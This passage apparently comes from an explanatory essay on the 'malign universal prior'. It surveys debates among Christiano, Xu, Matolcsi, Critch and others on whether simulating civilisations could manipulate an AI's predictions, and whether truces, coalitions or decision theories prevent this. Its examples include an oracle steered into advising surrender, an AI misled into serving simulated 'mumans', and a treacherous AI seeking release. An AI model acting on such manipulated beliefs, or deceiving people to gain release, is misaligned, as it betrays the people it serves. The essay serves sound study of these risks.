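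Soares doesn't reject updateless reasoning. He says he would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker without having made any commitment, because when he imagines refusing, he imagines dying in the desert. He also expects competent civilisations to look for points where their own history could have gone wrong, and to spend resources on behalf of the versions of themselves that failed. He doubts they would do the same for strangers who were badly placed from the start. Greenblatt thought the pool could be narrowed to civilisations that look about as competent as ours. He expected more than one in a thousand of these to survive even in bad cases, which would be enough to provide for the others.

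A civilisation in a simple world has a better excuse than Soares's non-smokers, because a complex world with other laws is hardly a version of its own history that went wrong. The terms are also poor even for a civilisation that doesn't yet know which world it is in. Greenblatt compared the pool to a deal in which people who may become fabulously rich promise a millionth of their wealth in exchange for health insurance if they don't become rich. When a civilisation is a million times more likely to be the manipulator than the target, restraint is a fair bargain only if the gain it gives up is no more than about a millionth of the loss it prevents.

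A young civilisation that hasn't worked out its physics might sincerely favour a truce. But by the time it can manipulate anyone, it has to know its physics well enough to find a channel, so it probably also knows that it is safe. In the same thread, Dai doubted that people today can bind their distant successors at all, since an adult who had promised as a child to spend a fortune on comic books would ignore the promise. Matolcsi thought the adult might keep it if it cost only a hundred-millionth of the fortune. Dai answered that successors who value every extra bit of resources equally would mind giving up that share more than people do now.

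The truce would then depend on civilisations that remain updateless after learning which world they are in, because they think it right. Anthony DiGiovanni, another commenter, saw no reason to do this. He cares only about the real world, and thinks it would be a mistake to act as if he also cared about worlds that turned out not to exist. Dai was puzzled that such a person would ever want to bind his later self, who will know more about which world is real. DiGiovanni replied that the later self has different incentives, like a hitchhiker who has already reached town. Dai also wrote that he no longer fully endorses updateless decision theory, although he still prefers it to any other specific approach he knows.

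## Cooperation among manipulators

In a truce, each civilisation asks what would happen if everyone in its position made the same choice. Manipulators can ask this about only each other, and not their targets. They might then stop competing and share the proceeds, which could make the targets worse off than if the manipulators had never cooperated.

### Opposed manipulators

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* considers the objection that manipulators would cancel each other out. If many civilisations with different values try to influence the same decision, they should push it in every direction about equally. Each can foresee this, so none would try.

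Even if the manipulators' biases cancelled perfectly, the target wouldn't get an honest prediction. Suppose a target asks whether a reactor design is safe. The honest program has 2 percent of the weight and correctly predicts that it is. Two manipulators have 49 percent each and predict opposite answers. Their biases cancel, but the target gives the correct answer a probability of only 51 percent, little better than a coin toss. Dai, whom Wyeth quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, also expects different simulators to push in different directions. He thinks a target would have strong reasons to study how those pushes are distributed, and shouldn't assume that they cancel.

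Xu doubts that manipulators would usually cooperate. A world's weight falls exponentially with the length of its description, so one simple world may outweigh all its rivals. If its description is 10 bits shorter than those of a hundred other worlds, it has about ten times as much weight as all of them together, and its civilisation has little need of partners. Civilisations with different values also care about different decisions, so perhaps very few of those interested in a given decision are simple enough to matter.

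One commenter expected an "intergalactic war" over what to write, because people care most about the values that set them apart from their neighbours. Xu replied that the exponential decay and acausal trade make such a war unlikely. This reply addresses rivals in other worlds, not the rivals in the same world that the commenter was worried about. But rivals in the same world can negotiate directly, so they should find it easier to cooperate than civilisations that never meet.

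### A lottery among equals

Xu then supposes that 100 civilisations have equal influence over a decision and want different things. Each could try to influence it with 1 percent probability, which Xu says would give each a hundredth of the resources in expectation. If the resources are vast enough, this may be a good deal for all of them. Xu thinks they would keep to this arrangement for the same reasons that lead people to functional decision theory.

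Suppose 100 manipulators use a lottery in which each acts with a probability of 1 percent, and a manipulator succeeds only if no other acts. Each would be tempted to cheat. If the other 99 keep to the lottery, a manipulator that always acts will be alone 37 percent of the time, while one that also keeps to the lottery will act alone only 0.37 percent of the time. A causal reasoner therefore always acts, but if all 100 do this, none succeeds. A functional reasoner chooses the probability for everyone at once, and the best common choice is 1 percent. The same reasoning applies to Hofstadter's game with a billion-dollar prize.

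However, the lottery doesn't give each civilisation a full hundredth of the decisions if they draw independently. The chance that exactly one acts is 100 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37 percent. The chance that nobody acts is 0.99¹⁰⁰, also about 37 percent, and in the remaining 26 percent of cases at least two act and clash. Each civilisation therefore wins 0.37 percent of them, or 0.63 percent if those that clash can divide the gains equally without loss.

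To get the full 1 percent, the civilisations have to correlate their draws so that exactly one acts each time. They can't communicate, but they have all simulated the same target. They could put the target's observations into a simple formula that gives a number from 1 to 100, and use that number to pick a winner from a list of civilisations ordered by simplicity. Each would have to choose the same formula and list. If they managed it, the target would be worse off, because one of them would always act, whereas with independent draws the target is left alone more than a third of the time.

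Tossing physical coins wouldn't work if the laws of a world don't determine the outcomes. The universal prior contains a program for every way the coins could land, and each civilisation acts in a hundredth of its programs by weight. All 100 civilisations would then try to influence every decision, each with a hundredth of its usual weight, and they would oppose each other as much as before.

### Competition and early bargains

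A critic of Christiano's argument thought each manipulator would have so many rivals that it would gain very little influence, and might prefer to use its computing power for something else. Christiano answered that anyone who assumes so many rivals has already conceded that the prior is malign. With few rivals, each manipulator would gain a lot of influence, so more civilisations would join in. He agreed that the returns fall as more join, but thought this would deter newcomers only once manipulators had a large majority of the weight.

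Suppose, as a toy example, that any civilisation can use 1 unit of resources to get as much weight as the honest program, and that controlling the decision is worth 100 units. Each manipulator receives a share of the 100 units equal to its share of the total weight, so with n manipulators each gets 100/(n + 1). Civilisations keep joining until there are 99 manipulators, each getting back only the 1 unit it used. Together they have 99 percent of the weight but make no net gain.

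The manipulators could do much better by cooperating. Their total profit is 100n/(n + 1) − n, which is highest when n is 9. Nine manipulators have 90 percent of the weight and make a profit of 81, which all 99 civilisations could share if the nine acted on behalf of everyone. This assumes that a common aim is worth as much to the civilisations in total as their separate aims. The target hardly benefits from having fewer manipulators, since the honest program still has only a tenth of the weight.

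In his story about a civilisation that discovers its physics is a small Turing machine, Christiano similarly thinks it fairly likely that rival manipulators would bargain early in their history to avoid wasting resources. They would then use just enough resources to dominate the prior together. Elsewhere he points out that manipulators who outweigh the honest program by a thousand to one have 99.9 percent of the weight between them, and would still have 99.8 percent if they acted half as often. He allows that competition from others for the same data might rule out this saving, but a bargain would remove that difficulty. He also expects manipulators to agree to use their influence for compromise values, though he calls this a minority view.

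DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* gives a reason to doubt the early bargains. Risking conflict may be a party's best strategy given what it knows beforehand, even though a conflict always leaves the parties worse off than some deal they could have made. Two civilisations that each expect the other to settle for less may both hold out for more. A young civilisation may find it easier to bargain because it doesn't yet know how strong it is, but it also knows less about its rivals and what they want. Wyeth adds that computable worlds may have trouble reasoning about each other at all.

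### Who belongs to the coalition

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, analyses a similar bargain, based on Oesterheld's idea of cooperation between distant parts of a large universe. Treutlein shows that the agents must all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions to reach an outcome that can't be improved for one of them without making another worse off. Manipulators who did this would all write the same data and wouldn't need a lottery. Each would get part of what it wants from every decision, which is better than getting everything it wants from one decision in a hundred if it has diminishing returns.

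Such a coalition would also weaken the defence of choosing a universal machine from precise historical data. Xu notes that this defence assumes the manipulators can't coordinate acausally. If they can, a civilisation might still try to manipulate the target, knowing that whichever member the machine favours will serve the whole coalition.

The members still have to choose the same weights without talking to each other. Treutlein suggests that they might converge on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains compared with having no deal. But some members may do better by leaving the others out, as in two of Treutlein's three-player examples.

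| | First player | Second player | Third player |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game 1:** no cooperation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nash bargain among all three | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.67 |
| First two cooperate alone | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| **Game 2:** no cooperation | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| First two cooperate alone | 8 | 8 | 5 |

In the first game, the third player can do little for the other two, so they prefer to cooperate without it. Their deal neither helps nor harms it. In the second game, the third player benefits when the other two pursue separate aims, and it loses 10 when they find a common aim. Any deal that prevented this loss would leave somebody worse off than they could be, since the first two can get 8 each on their own and the third would have to get at least 15.

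A target with nothing to offer is in the same position as the third player in the first game. If rivalry between manipulators has been protecting the target, its position is closer to the third player's in the second game. Under the independent lottery, the target was left alone more than a third of the time, but it loses that protection when the manipulators unite.

### Norms against manipulation

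The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch expects distant civilisations to agree on something more benign, which he calls "acausal normalcy". He thinks they will care less about deals with particular partners than about norms that a wide community of civilisations could endorse. Each can reason about what the others would support, knowing that the others are doing the same. Critch argues that this reasoning can reach a conclusion without an infinite regress, and without any civilisation having to simulate another.

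Critch expects respect for boundaries to be one of these norms, by which he means getting the consent of whoever is on the other side. Two of his examples closely fit the universal prior, though he wasn't writing about it. One is that civilisations should get our consent before they invade our surroundings with copies of themselves. The other is that anyone we allow to influence our beliefs should give us ones that are "true and helpful rather than false or harmful". Manipulators who followed these norms would leave their targets' predictions alone.

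Critch and Christiano both expect broad agreement between civilisations that never meet, but Critch's version would protect the targets. It is hard to say which version is more likely. Critch suggests that norms about boundaries are probably common but doesn't argue for this in detail, and he strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't automatically discover and obey such norms. He mentions that communities could refuse to trade with those who break them. This might restrain a manipulator that needs partners, but a civilisation that dominates the prior by itself would lose little if others refused to trade with it. One reader made the related point that beings probably lose interest in cooperation as they become more powerful. Uncertainty about their rank may temper this, but manipulators who understand their own physics can remove much of that uncertainty.

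In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares says that people often mistakenly think of agents who use functional or updateless decision theory as friendly towards each other. His example is the suggestion that an AI that only wants to make something like paperclips would leave humanity a few stars on game-theoretic grounds. This implies that functional decision theory can stop manipulators from wasting resources on fighting each other, but gives them no reason to consider a target's losses unless they care about the target or need something from it.

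### What targets can offer

Targets that could themselves become manipulators can offer restraint, which the truce game depends on. Other targets have less to bargain with. They could offer resources, but going by Treutlein's model, the gains from trade may be small if the two sides give each other little weight. In an example with two types of agent, where utility grows with the square root of resources, halving the probability that each type assigns to meeting the other cuts these gains to roughly a quarter. The gains fall more slowly if utility is logarithmic.

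The target would also need to know whether the manipulators were keeping the deal. Soares describes people deciding whether to release an AI that might give them half the universe. If they would release it on a vague guess that it has a 50 percent chance of keeping its word, they would also release treacherous AIs that look the same to them, so the AI gains nothing by being trustworthy. Similarly, a target that would reward manipulators without being able to tell which ones kept the deal gives them no reason to leave its predictions alone.

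A user's strongest leverage may be that it can stop using the prior. In the earlier game between a user and a manipulator, both sides averaged zero, and the user benefited from relying on the prior only if the chance of manipulation was below 10 percent. A coalition could adopt a policy of writing false data slightly less than 10 percent of the time. Users who knew this would always rely on the prior, and the coalition would gain about 9.9 per decision, since each manipulation has a net payoff of 99. Competing manipulators couldn't sustain this policy, because each would gain by manipulating a little more, until users stopped relying on the prior. A coalition might therefore leave most predictions alone so that it could keep exploiting the rest.

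How much those exploited decisions harm the target depends partly on the compromise values. Xu discusses an idea of Christiano's in which a desperate humanity uses the universal prior to construct a utility function that will control the entire future. Manipulators would care a lot about this decision, so the utility function would probably represent the values of some simulated universe. But Xu thinks it might also contain some fraction of human values if the arguments about acausal trade and values handshakes are right. A commenter pointed out that the prior itself doesn't favour agents who trade over those who don't, and Xu agreed.

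Suppose the compromise gave human values 1 percent of the universe. People who wanted a flourishing civilisation and cared little about its size might lose almost nothing, while those who valued every galaxy equally would lose 99 percent of what they could have had. If humanity tried this because it expected to lose everything otherwise, even the second group would gain.

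## Whether a target's decision theory can protect its predictions

A target may be able to protect its predictions by making manipulation pointless, without offering its manipulators anything. As *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains, manipulators want to predict well only in worlds where doing so gains them influence. They gain none over a target that would never act on a manipulated prediction, so they have no reason to imitate its data. This defence works even if the manipulators have a different decision procedure, are safe from manipulation themselves and don't care about the target. They only have to foresee that the target will refuse, and they already have to simulate the target.

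### Refusal as a third option

In the earlier game between a user and a manipulator, the user could rely on the universal prior or do without it, and gained nothing on average either way. Now add a third option, a filter that removes the manipulators' programs and rescales the weights of the others. If the honest program has 2 percent of the weight and the manipulators have the other 98, filtering gives the honest program all of it. Suppose that running the filter costs 0.1 and the other payoffs are as before. (All the figures are again illustrative.)

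| | Manipulator refrains | Manipulator writes false data |
|---|---|---|
| **User relies on the prior** | user 1, manipulator 0 | user −9, manipulator 99 |
| **User filters the prior** | user 0.9, manipulator 0 | user 0.9, manipulator −1 |
| **User does without it** | both 0 | user 0, manipulator −1 |

The user gets 0.9 by filtering, whatever the manipulator does. But once manipulation has stopped, the user could gain another 0.1 by switching the filter off. A causal reasoner who takes the manipulator's restraint as given will switch it off, and a manipulator who foresees this will write false data. A functional reasoner leaves the filter on, because it treats the manipulator's forecast as depending on its own policy. So the user's decision theory matters, although the manipulator's doesn't.

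The user doesn't have to refuse every time. As in the earlier game, a manipulator gains from writing false data only if the user would act on them more than 1 percent of the time. But if one set of simulations serves a thousand decisions, the manipulator gives up only 0.001 per decision, and to deter it the user must act on false data no more than one time in 100,000.

The user also has to ignore the manipulators rather than oppose them. If it did the opposite of whatever they seemed to want, they could steer it by pretending to want the opposite of their real goal.

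The filter itself is the hard part, because the user has to know which programs to remove.

### Whether an agent can refuse its own beliefs

Two commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* disagreed about whether a decision theory could replace the filter. One suspected that the malign prior is more a problem of decision theory than of belief. On this view, simulators will try to invade an agent's prior only if the agent would act as though they had succeeded.

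The commenter drew a comparison with a predictor like the one in Newcomb's problem, who puts a million dollars in a closed box only if she foresees that the player will take that box alone and leave a visible thousand dollars behind. A player whose decision theory tells him to take only the closed box will think it very unlikely that she has predicted he'll take both, so knowing his own policy changes his beliefs about the world he is in.

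The commenter also sketched this more formally. Let O be the observations of an agent A. Let q be the real world, and let q′ be the world in which a manipulator M has simulated all of those observations in order to influence A. M is malign with respect to A if

P(q given O) < P(q′ given O).

M will run the simulation only if it expects to influence A, so the probability of q′ should also depend on a supposition L about how A's decision procedure works. If L is that A takes the simulation into account, P(q′ given O and L) is as high as it can be. If L is that A ignores the simulation, the probability is zero. The real world then has more weight, and M is no longer malign with respect to A.

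The other commenter didn't see how any decision theory could help if the manipulators are corrupting the agent's beliefs. An agent needs a model of its situation to apply a decision theory, and it gets that model from its prior. Malign agents in the prior don't look like malign agents to whoever has the prior: "They're just beliefs about the way the world is." Any suspicion the agent has that its beliefs are being manipulated is also only a belief.

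The first commenter imagined an agent going about its daily life and wondering whether a demon was simulating it and would punish it for disobeying. The sceptic instead pictured an agent whose world model is a black box that suddenly predicts disaster for most of the available actions, so this agent isn't reasoning about a demon it could defy. The first commenter admitted that nobody has a formal account of suppositions like L, and the two never agreed on what it would mean for the agent not to take the simulation into account.

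The argument that an agent can refuse to be manipulated requires an agent that can examine its hypotheses. Such an agent might notice that a prediction gets most of its weight from simple worlds whose inhabitants would benefit if the agent believed it. This isn't possible for an agent that receives only the final probability. Both kinds of agent seem possible, but the universal prior's formula supplies only the probability.

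Even for the first kind, a probability of zero is too low. M might predict A badly, or might be imitating the same data because other reasoners have observed it and won't refuse. The world q′ then keeps some of its weight, perhaps most of it. A could still have a good reason to ignore the simulation if it cares mainly about what happens in the real world, but that reason comes from its values, not from confidence that it isn't in a simulation.

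### An oracle that only predicts

A pure predictor can't refuse, because it has no goals and so no reason to adopt one policy over another. David Matolcsi describes one in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024). In his example, humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. A neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory, and people ask the oracle how likely their president is to approve of the outcome in ten years if they go to war, and how likely if they give in.

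By ordinary reasoning, the humans would win the war, and the demands are burdensome and unjust. But the oracle reasons that short simulations of an oracle at a pivotal moment take little compute, so there could be millions of them for each real case. It concludes that it is probably in one. One natural motive for running such simulations is to influence real oracles that reason as it does. The oracle judges that the aliens' values are probably more common among civilisations than human values, so the simulators are more likely to favour the aliens. Simulators who favour the aliens would show the president disapproving after a war and approving after a concession. The oracle therefore predicts that giving in is more likely to win the president's approval.

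This story does not depend on the universal prior. Matolcsi thinks the prior matters little to the argument and mainly provides a way to weight moments if the universe is infinite, when counting simulations no longer makes sense. In his version, the simulators outweigh reality by running a great many simulations, whereas with the universal prior they might run only one, in a place with a very short description. He considers the two arguments otherwise the same.

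The people who asked the question might reasonably assign different probabilities than the oracle does. In Matolcsi's story, a farmer's planet is about to pass to the aliens. He objects that nobody would simulate a destitute farmer in detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed, but it believes the simulation contains only the oracle and its observations, including the one sentence it has heard him speak.

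One could force the oracle to assume that the humans are as real as it is. Matolcsi doubts this would help much. Simulating everyone on Earth would still take few resources compared with what the simulators could gain, because many pivotal decisions will come before humanity has spread far into space, and those decisions could shape the future of a whole universe.

The question also gives manipulators an unusually safe way to lie, because it requires predictions about both war and concession, and people will choose only one. If the oracle predicts that war would end badly, people will concede and never find out whether it was right. The manipulators therefore lose no weight for lying, as with any decision that gets no feedback. Another commenter under Wyeth's post made the general point that manipulators can lie about options the target is unlikely to choose.

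The oracle's users do have a policy, since they can decide not to act on its advice. But they can't tell whether it recommends a treaty because of simulators or because the war would go badly. They have a better chance of avoiding manipulation earlier, when they decide what kind of oracle to build and what to ask it. Some commenters on the malign prior therefore see the typical victim as a naive module that works out where it is most likely to be and acts on the answer. They expect an agent with a good decision theory to notice which worlds contain manipulators and ignore those worlds.

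### Weighting outcomes by their stakes

Matolcsi thinks the biggest mistake was to ask for probabilities at all. In the real case, large parts of a universe depend on where the border runs. In a simulation, people control only what the simulators give them. Anyone who cares about the total amount of good should therefore weight each case by both its probability and how much the decision matters there.

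Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 instances of the decision-maker are in simulations. Each simulated instance controls one unit of resources, while the unsimulated one controls a million. Suppose also that humanity uses its resources well if the president approves, and gets nothing from them if the president disapproves. The chances of approval in the first two rows are invented.

| | War | Concession |
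|---|---|---|
| Chance of approval in the real case | 90% | 20% |
| Chance of approval in a simulation | 0% | 100% |
| Overall probability of approval | 0.09% | 99.92% |
| Expected units of resources used well | 900 | 201 |

The oracle reports the third row and recommends concession. In the fourth row, war leads concession by more than four to one, although the probabilities are the same. Almost all of the 900 units and the 201 units come from the one-in-a-thousand chance that the decision is real.

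This protection doesn't require an unusual decision theory, but the reasoner must value results in the world and not only want to predict its next observation correctly. A causal reasoner who is 99.9 percent sure of being in a simulation gets the figures in the table. An updateless reasoner who chooses for all 1,000 instances at once compares 900,000 units with 200,999, which gives the same ratio.

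The target also has to value more than its own reward. AIXI-tl, the agent in Nelson's example, receives the same kind of reward signal inside a simulation as outside, so it has no more at stake in the real case. Matolcsi likewise admits he has no good answer for selfish people and suspects the ordinary idea of selfishness may be incoherent.

He applies the same reasoning to himself. As he writes about simulations, he thinks it fairly likely that he is in a short-lived one, and that a message thanking him for his work may appear in the sky before it ends. He still wouldn't take a friend's 100-dollar bet on it, because money would be worthless to him if his world were about to end, so he bets, with small adjustments, as if he were in the real world.

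Christiano came to a similar view in his exchange with Kosoy under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. He proposed what he called a decision-theoretic approach, in which an agent chooses actions by their expected utility and uses induction only to help it do so. Malign hypotheses may then dominate the agent's expectations about what it will experience, but not about the things it values. Kosoy answered that her physicalist proposal already does something like this, since it evaluates whole policies and has no separate role for subjective expectations.

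A drawback of Christiano's approach is that induction would no longer work as a separate component whose predictions other people could use. An agent built this way can make good decisions while still being almost certain that it is in a simulation, so someone who asked it only what it expected to see next would get the manipulated answer.

### What simulators could pay

Simulators can try to raise the stakes in the simulations. In the example, war is better for the target than concession by 700,000 units in the real case. To make up for this, the simulators would have to give the 999 simulated instances about 700 units each for conceding, or 700,000 in total, which is as much as the target stood to lose. Running more simulations doesn't let them avoid this if each has to contain resources that the target values.

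Matolcsi allows for very large simulations and simulators who reward people in the outer universe. He still expects real decisions to matter more because real worlds are altogether bigger than simulated ones, so a decision made in the huge outer universe would matter even more. This seems right if a unit of resources is worth the same everywhere. But if the target weights worlds by the universal prior, and the simulators' world has 2²⁰ times the weight of its own, a total reward of about 0.67 units would be enough.

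The same problem arises within a single world if the target also weights moments by how easy they are to point to. Matolcsi finds this idea very strange. A friend of his who accepts it told him that humanity had greatly benefited "our souls" by creating the hottest object in the known universe, because this made people near it easier to point to. On this view, a simulation in a conspicuous place could matter more than a whole galaxy that is hard to find. Weighting by stakes then no longer protects the target, because the same weights make the simulation both probable and important.

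A commenter under Wyeth's post similarly described manipulation as an unfavourable acausal trade. Simulators with a more sensible prior than the target's could get it to exchange its whole universe for a small share of theirs. This would be a good trade by the target's own standards if its weights expressed what it cared about, but the simulators would be cheating it if the weights were only a poor estimate, perhaps because of an arbitrary choice of universal machine.

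Wyeth replied that the danger was smaller for causal reasoners, who won't make acausal trades with worlds they don't believe they are in. The commenter thought this was a misconception, because others can influence a causal reasoner acausally even if it doesn't try to influence anyone that way. If it learns that 99.9 percent of its copies are in simulations where obedience brings an immense reward, it will obey, because it expects its act to cause the reward.

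Wyeth answered that the reasoner will learn not to trust such promises once the rewards fail to arrive. Threats may stay credible for longer, because a reasoner who always obeys never learns whether anyone would have carried them out. The commenter pointed out that the reasoner may discover even a broken promise too late, if it has already done something irreversible in return, such as handing over power.

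In his exchange with Christiano, Kosoy noted that the attack is similar in structure to acausal bargaining between an AI and the attacker, so a decision theory that blocks such bargains might also block the attack. However, a target that refused every such bargain would also turn down trades that were good by its own standards.

### Agents that are still learning what to value

Weighting by stakes assumes that the agent already knows its utility function. In an Alignment Forum discussion of Christiano's argument, one commenter granted that an agent with known values would act as if it were outside the simulation, because its copies there have far more influence. But an AI that has to discover its utility function needs a process for doing so, which manipulators can attack.

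For example, an AI might infer what people want by watching what they do. The commenter imagined a distant superintelligence called Mu that simulates such an AI and fills the simulation with "mumans", beings that look and act human but want what Mu wants. The unsimulated AI has the same data as the simulated one. If it gives most of its weight to Mu's simulation, it will conclude that the beings it is supposed to serve are probably mumans.

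This can turn an updateless agent's strength into a weakness, as the earlier numbers show. Suppose the AI is 99.9 percent sure it should serve mumans, and units of human and muman value are comparable. If it reasons causally, it expects to control one unit of value if the mumans are real and a million if the humans are. Serving mumans then has an expected value of about 1 and serving humans 1,000, so it serves humans.

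If the AI instead chooses one policy for all its instances, that policy controls the unsimulated million units in either case. If mumans also care what happens there, serving them is now worth at least 999,000, against about 1,000 for serving humans. The stakes are the same whichever values are correct, so the corrupted probability determines whom the AI serves. This argument assumes that the AI uses its observations to settle its values but is updateless about everything else, which may be an incoherent design.

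In his exchange with Kosoy, Christiano raised the same difficulty for his own approach. If one defines an agent's utility by applying the universal prior to its experiences, for instance to learn what a human wants, the definition seems open to attack again. He thought this would be true even if Kosoy's proposal had removed the manipulators' advantage from pointers.

A second commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion asked why the AI couldn't ignore simulations. Mu can only corrupt what simulated AIs learn, so an unsimulated AI that disregards Mu should discover the correct values. The reply, which the commenter accepted, was that nobody knows how to specify which hypotheses the AI should ignore. An agent that already had the right values might judge this case by case, but one that is still learning its values needs a definition beforehand.

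One suggestion is for the agent to give a prior probability of zero to every world in which another AI is simulating it. A superintelligence powerful enough to reproduce the agent's whole reachable universe could defeat this rule. The designers would also have to build the rule in from the start, which may be impossible if they produce the AI by training a large model on examples.

A ban on simulation hypotheses could also prevent the agent from recognising a true hypothesis. Kosoy asked Christiano to suppose that the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism, had the value that simulators tend to prefer, and that nothing else explained it. An AI that reasoned about simulators would then be responding to evidence that humans would also accept, but an AI that assigned simulations a prior of zero could never take it into account.

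## Limits on what the parties can compute

In Christiano's argument, civilisations search other worlds for someone who uses the universal prior. No program can compute that prior, so no civilisation inside a program can use it or simulate anyone who does. The blogger nostalgebraist thinks this leaves a gap in the argument. The same limit could undermine a truce, because civilisations that can't work out what others will do have less reason to treat their choices as linked.

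### Using a prior that nobody can compute

The objection is that the manipulators face a different obstacle depending on whether the world they are searching is computable. If its physics allows uncomputable processes, someone there might use the exact prior, which is certainly affected by what the manipulators write. But the manipulators are a civilisation inside a program, so they can't simulate such a world or foresee what anyone would do with the prior. If the world is computable, they can simulate it, but the people there can use only an approximation of the prior. The manipulators may be able to foresee what those people do with the approximation, but someone still has to show that they can influence it.

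One obstacle is delay. Suppose the target's approximation of the universal prior runs many programs, including the one that computes the manipulators' world. To see what the target will read, the manipulators have to simulate a world that simulates them, along with a great many irrelevant galaxies and programs, so their simulation always runs behind. If each loop is a thousand times slower (an illustrative figure), an event in year ten million of the manipulators' history appears in their simulation in year ten billion, when they can no longer change it. They could guess that the target will keep reading a channel it has read before, but to decide what to write there, they would have to forecast the target's world far beyond the part they have simulated.

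Another obstacle is that people who use a prior in practice want quick answers, so their prior would probably favour fast programs. It might, for instance, divide each program's weight by its running time, so that each doubling of the time lowers the weight by one bit. A manipulators' program that takes a billion times as long as the honest one would then lose about 30 bits relative to it, which is most or all of the selection advantage in Xu's estimates. Only the ratio of the running times matters, and the honest program may also be very slow if it computes a whole universe.

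Several commenters replied that approximations are good enough. One can run the first N programs for N steps each and add up the weights of those that have produced the right output. As N grows, the total approaches the true value from below. The blogger answered that nobody can ever tell how close the total is. One commenter also noted that manipulators contribute nothing to the total until N is large enough to run their world until it produces output. Only a target with enormous computing power would be exposed to manipulation this way.

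The target can't run the manipulators' world step by step while the manipulators predict the target step by step, because each side would have to do more computing than the other. At least one side therefore needs a shortcut.

People often use shortcuts to predict one another. One commenter imagined being among ten experts whom a government consults. An expert can guess which signals of competence the officials will trust, and exploit them, without cloning the government and the other nine experts. Another commenter objected that the other nine can do the same, so this strategy can't work for everyone. The first replied that this makes it a game, which the best player will win. A chess program likewise has to account for an opponent who is anticipating its moves, and it can play well even if it treats the moves deep in its search as random.

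The disagreement then turned to the common practice of studying a perfect version of a system and correcting for imperfections later. That works if small errors have small effects, but nostalgebraist compared this case to the flow of air over a wing. A thin layer of air next to the surface behaves differently from the rest, and a theory that leaves it out gets the large-scale flow wrong. An approximate prior contains civilisations that use a rougher approximation, which contains civilisations that use a rougher one still, and nobody knows what happens as the series continues. The commenter who had suggested the chess example thought the errors probably stay small, but wasn't very confident, and neither side had a mathematical model.

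### Whether the attack or the truce suffers more

To attack, manipulators have to reproduce the target's record in detail. For a truce, a civilisation only has to predict whether others in its position refrain from attacking. It might be able to do this by reasoning generally about which kinds of civilisation are common and what they want. Between civilisations with equal computing power, a shortage of it should therefore hinder an attack before it hinders a truce.

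In the same discussion, nostalgebraist argued for a truce, on the grounds that "dupes" and "con men" are on an equal footing if both live inside programs. A commenter at first expected that people would generally stop using the unfiltered prior instead, but came to accept that a truce would let everyone keep relying on it.

The incentive to cheat also changes if the target reasons abstractly, considering only what civilisations in simple worlds generally do and not examining any particular one. A civilisation that breaks the truce alone then changes nothing and wastes its resources, so a causal reasoner has no motive to manipulate the target. Only a civilisation that regards its choice as shared with many others has a motive, and that is also the kind of civilisation that can take part in a truce.

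A weak target facing a strong manipulator is in a worse position. The manipulator can still simulate the target in detail, but the target can work out almost nothing specific about the manipulator. Limits on computation therefore barely weaken the attack, while removing the target's reason to expect restraint.

### Proofs instead of simulations

Two agents who each decide by simulating the other never finish. The first agent's simulation of the second has to contain the second's simulation of the first, and so on. They could stop at a fixed depth, but they would then have to assume an arbitrary answer for the innermost simulation, and the result might depend on that answer.

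Two programs can use proofs to cooperate without either one running the other. Suppose they play a Prisoner's Dilemma and each can read the other's source code. Each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that both will cooperate. It states that if a formal system can prove "if p is provable, then p is true", the system can also prove p. Let p be the statement that both programs cooperate. If p has a proof, each program will find that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate itself, which makes p true. The system can check this reasoning by examining the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it can prove p, and both programs cooperate.

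This version assumes that the programs can search forever. In 2019 Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for systems limited to proofs of a certain length. If the limit is large enough, and the system can prove that a proof of a statement p within the limit would make p true, then it can prove p. Two programs with large but finite limits therefore still cooperate. The limits don't have to be equal, so the weaker program must be able to find the proof but doesn't have to be able to simulate the stronger one. A defector can't exploit these programs, because a sound system contains no proof that a defector will cooperate.

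A truce could work in the same way if each civilisation refrained from manipulation once it found a proof that the other would too. But each would need the other's source code. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) cites Critch's paper among many works on cooperation between similar agents, which often assume that the agents have access to each other's source code.

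Civilisations in separate worlds can't send each other their code. By listing all short programs, each could write down the one that computes the other's world, but it wouldn't know which one that was. Even if it knew, it would have the laws of physics and the starting conditions, not a compact decision procedure. What the inhabitants decide depends on a long history, and a proof about their decision may be no shorter than that history. Critch's result needs each side to be able to read the other, but when a manipulator simulates its target, only the manipulator can study the other side's reasoning closely.

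### Priors that contain one another

Agents that can't read each other's code might still learn to predict each other. This requires each agent's prior to give some weight to what the other actually does, a condition that game theorists call a grain of truth. The condition is hard to satisfy because each agent's best policy depends on its prior. If we add the first agent's policy to the second agent's prior, the second agent's best policy changes, so we have to add that new policy to the first agent's prior, and so on. Starting from the universal prior doesn't help, because an ideal agent that uses it is not among the programs the prior covers.

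A reflective oracle solves the problem in theory. It is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, such as whether a program outputs a 1 with probability greater than one half. If a program asks this question about itself and then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, any definite answer will be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs a 1 exactly half the time, and the answer is consistent.

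Meulemans and colleagues recount how this work developed. Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist. In 2016 Leike and colleagues showed that a computation can approach one in the limit, and used reflective oracles to define a class of worlds, some of which contain agents with priors over that same class. In 2025 Wyeth and co-authors did the same for agents that also predict their own actions. In another 2025 paper, Wyeth and Hutter showed that when an agent applies an ordinary universal prior to its actions and observations together, its behaviour falls outside that prior, and it fails to learn some sequences as a result.

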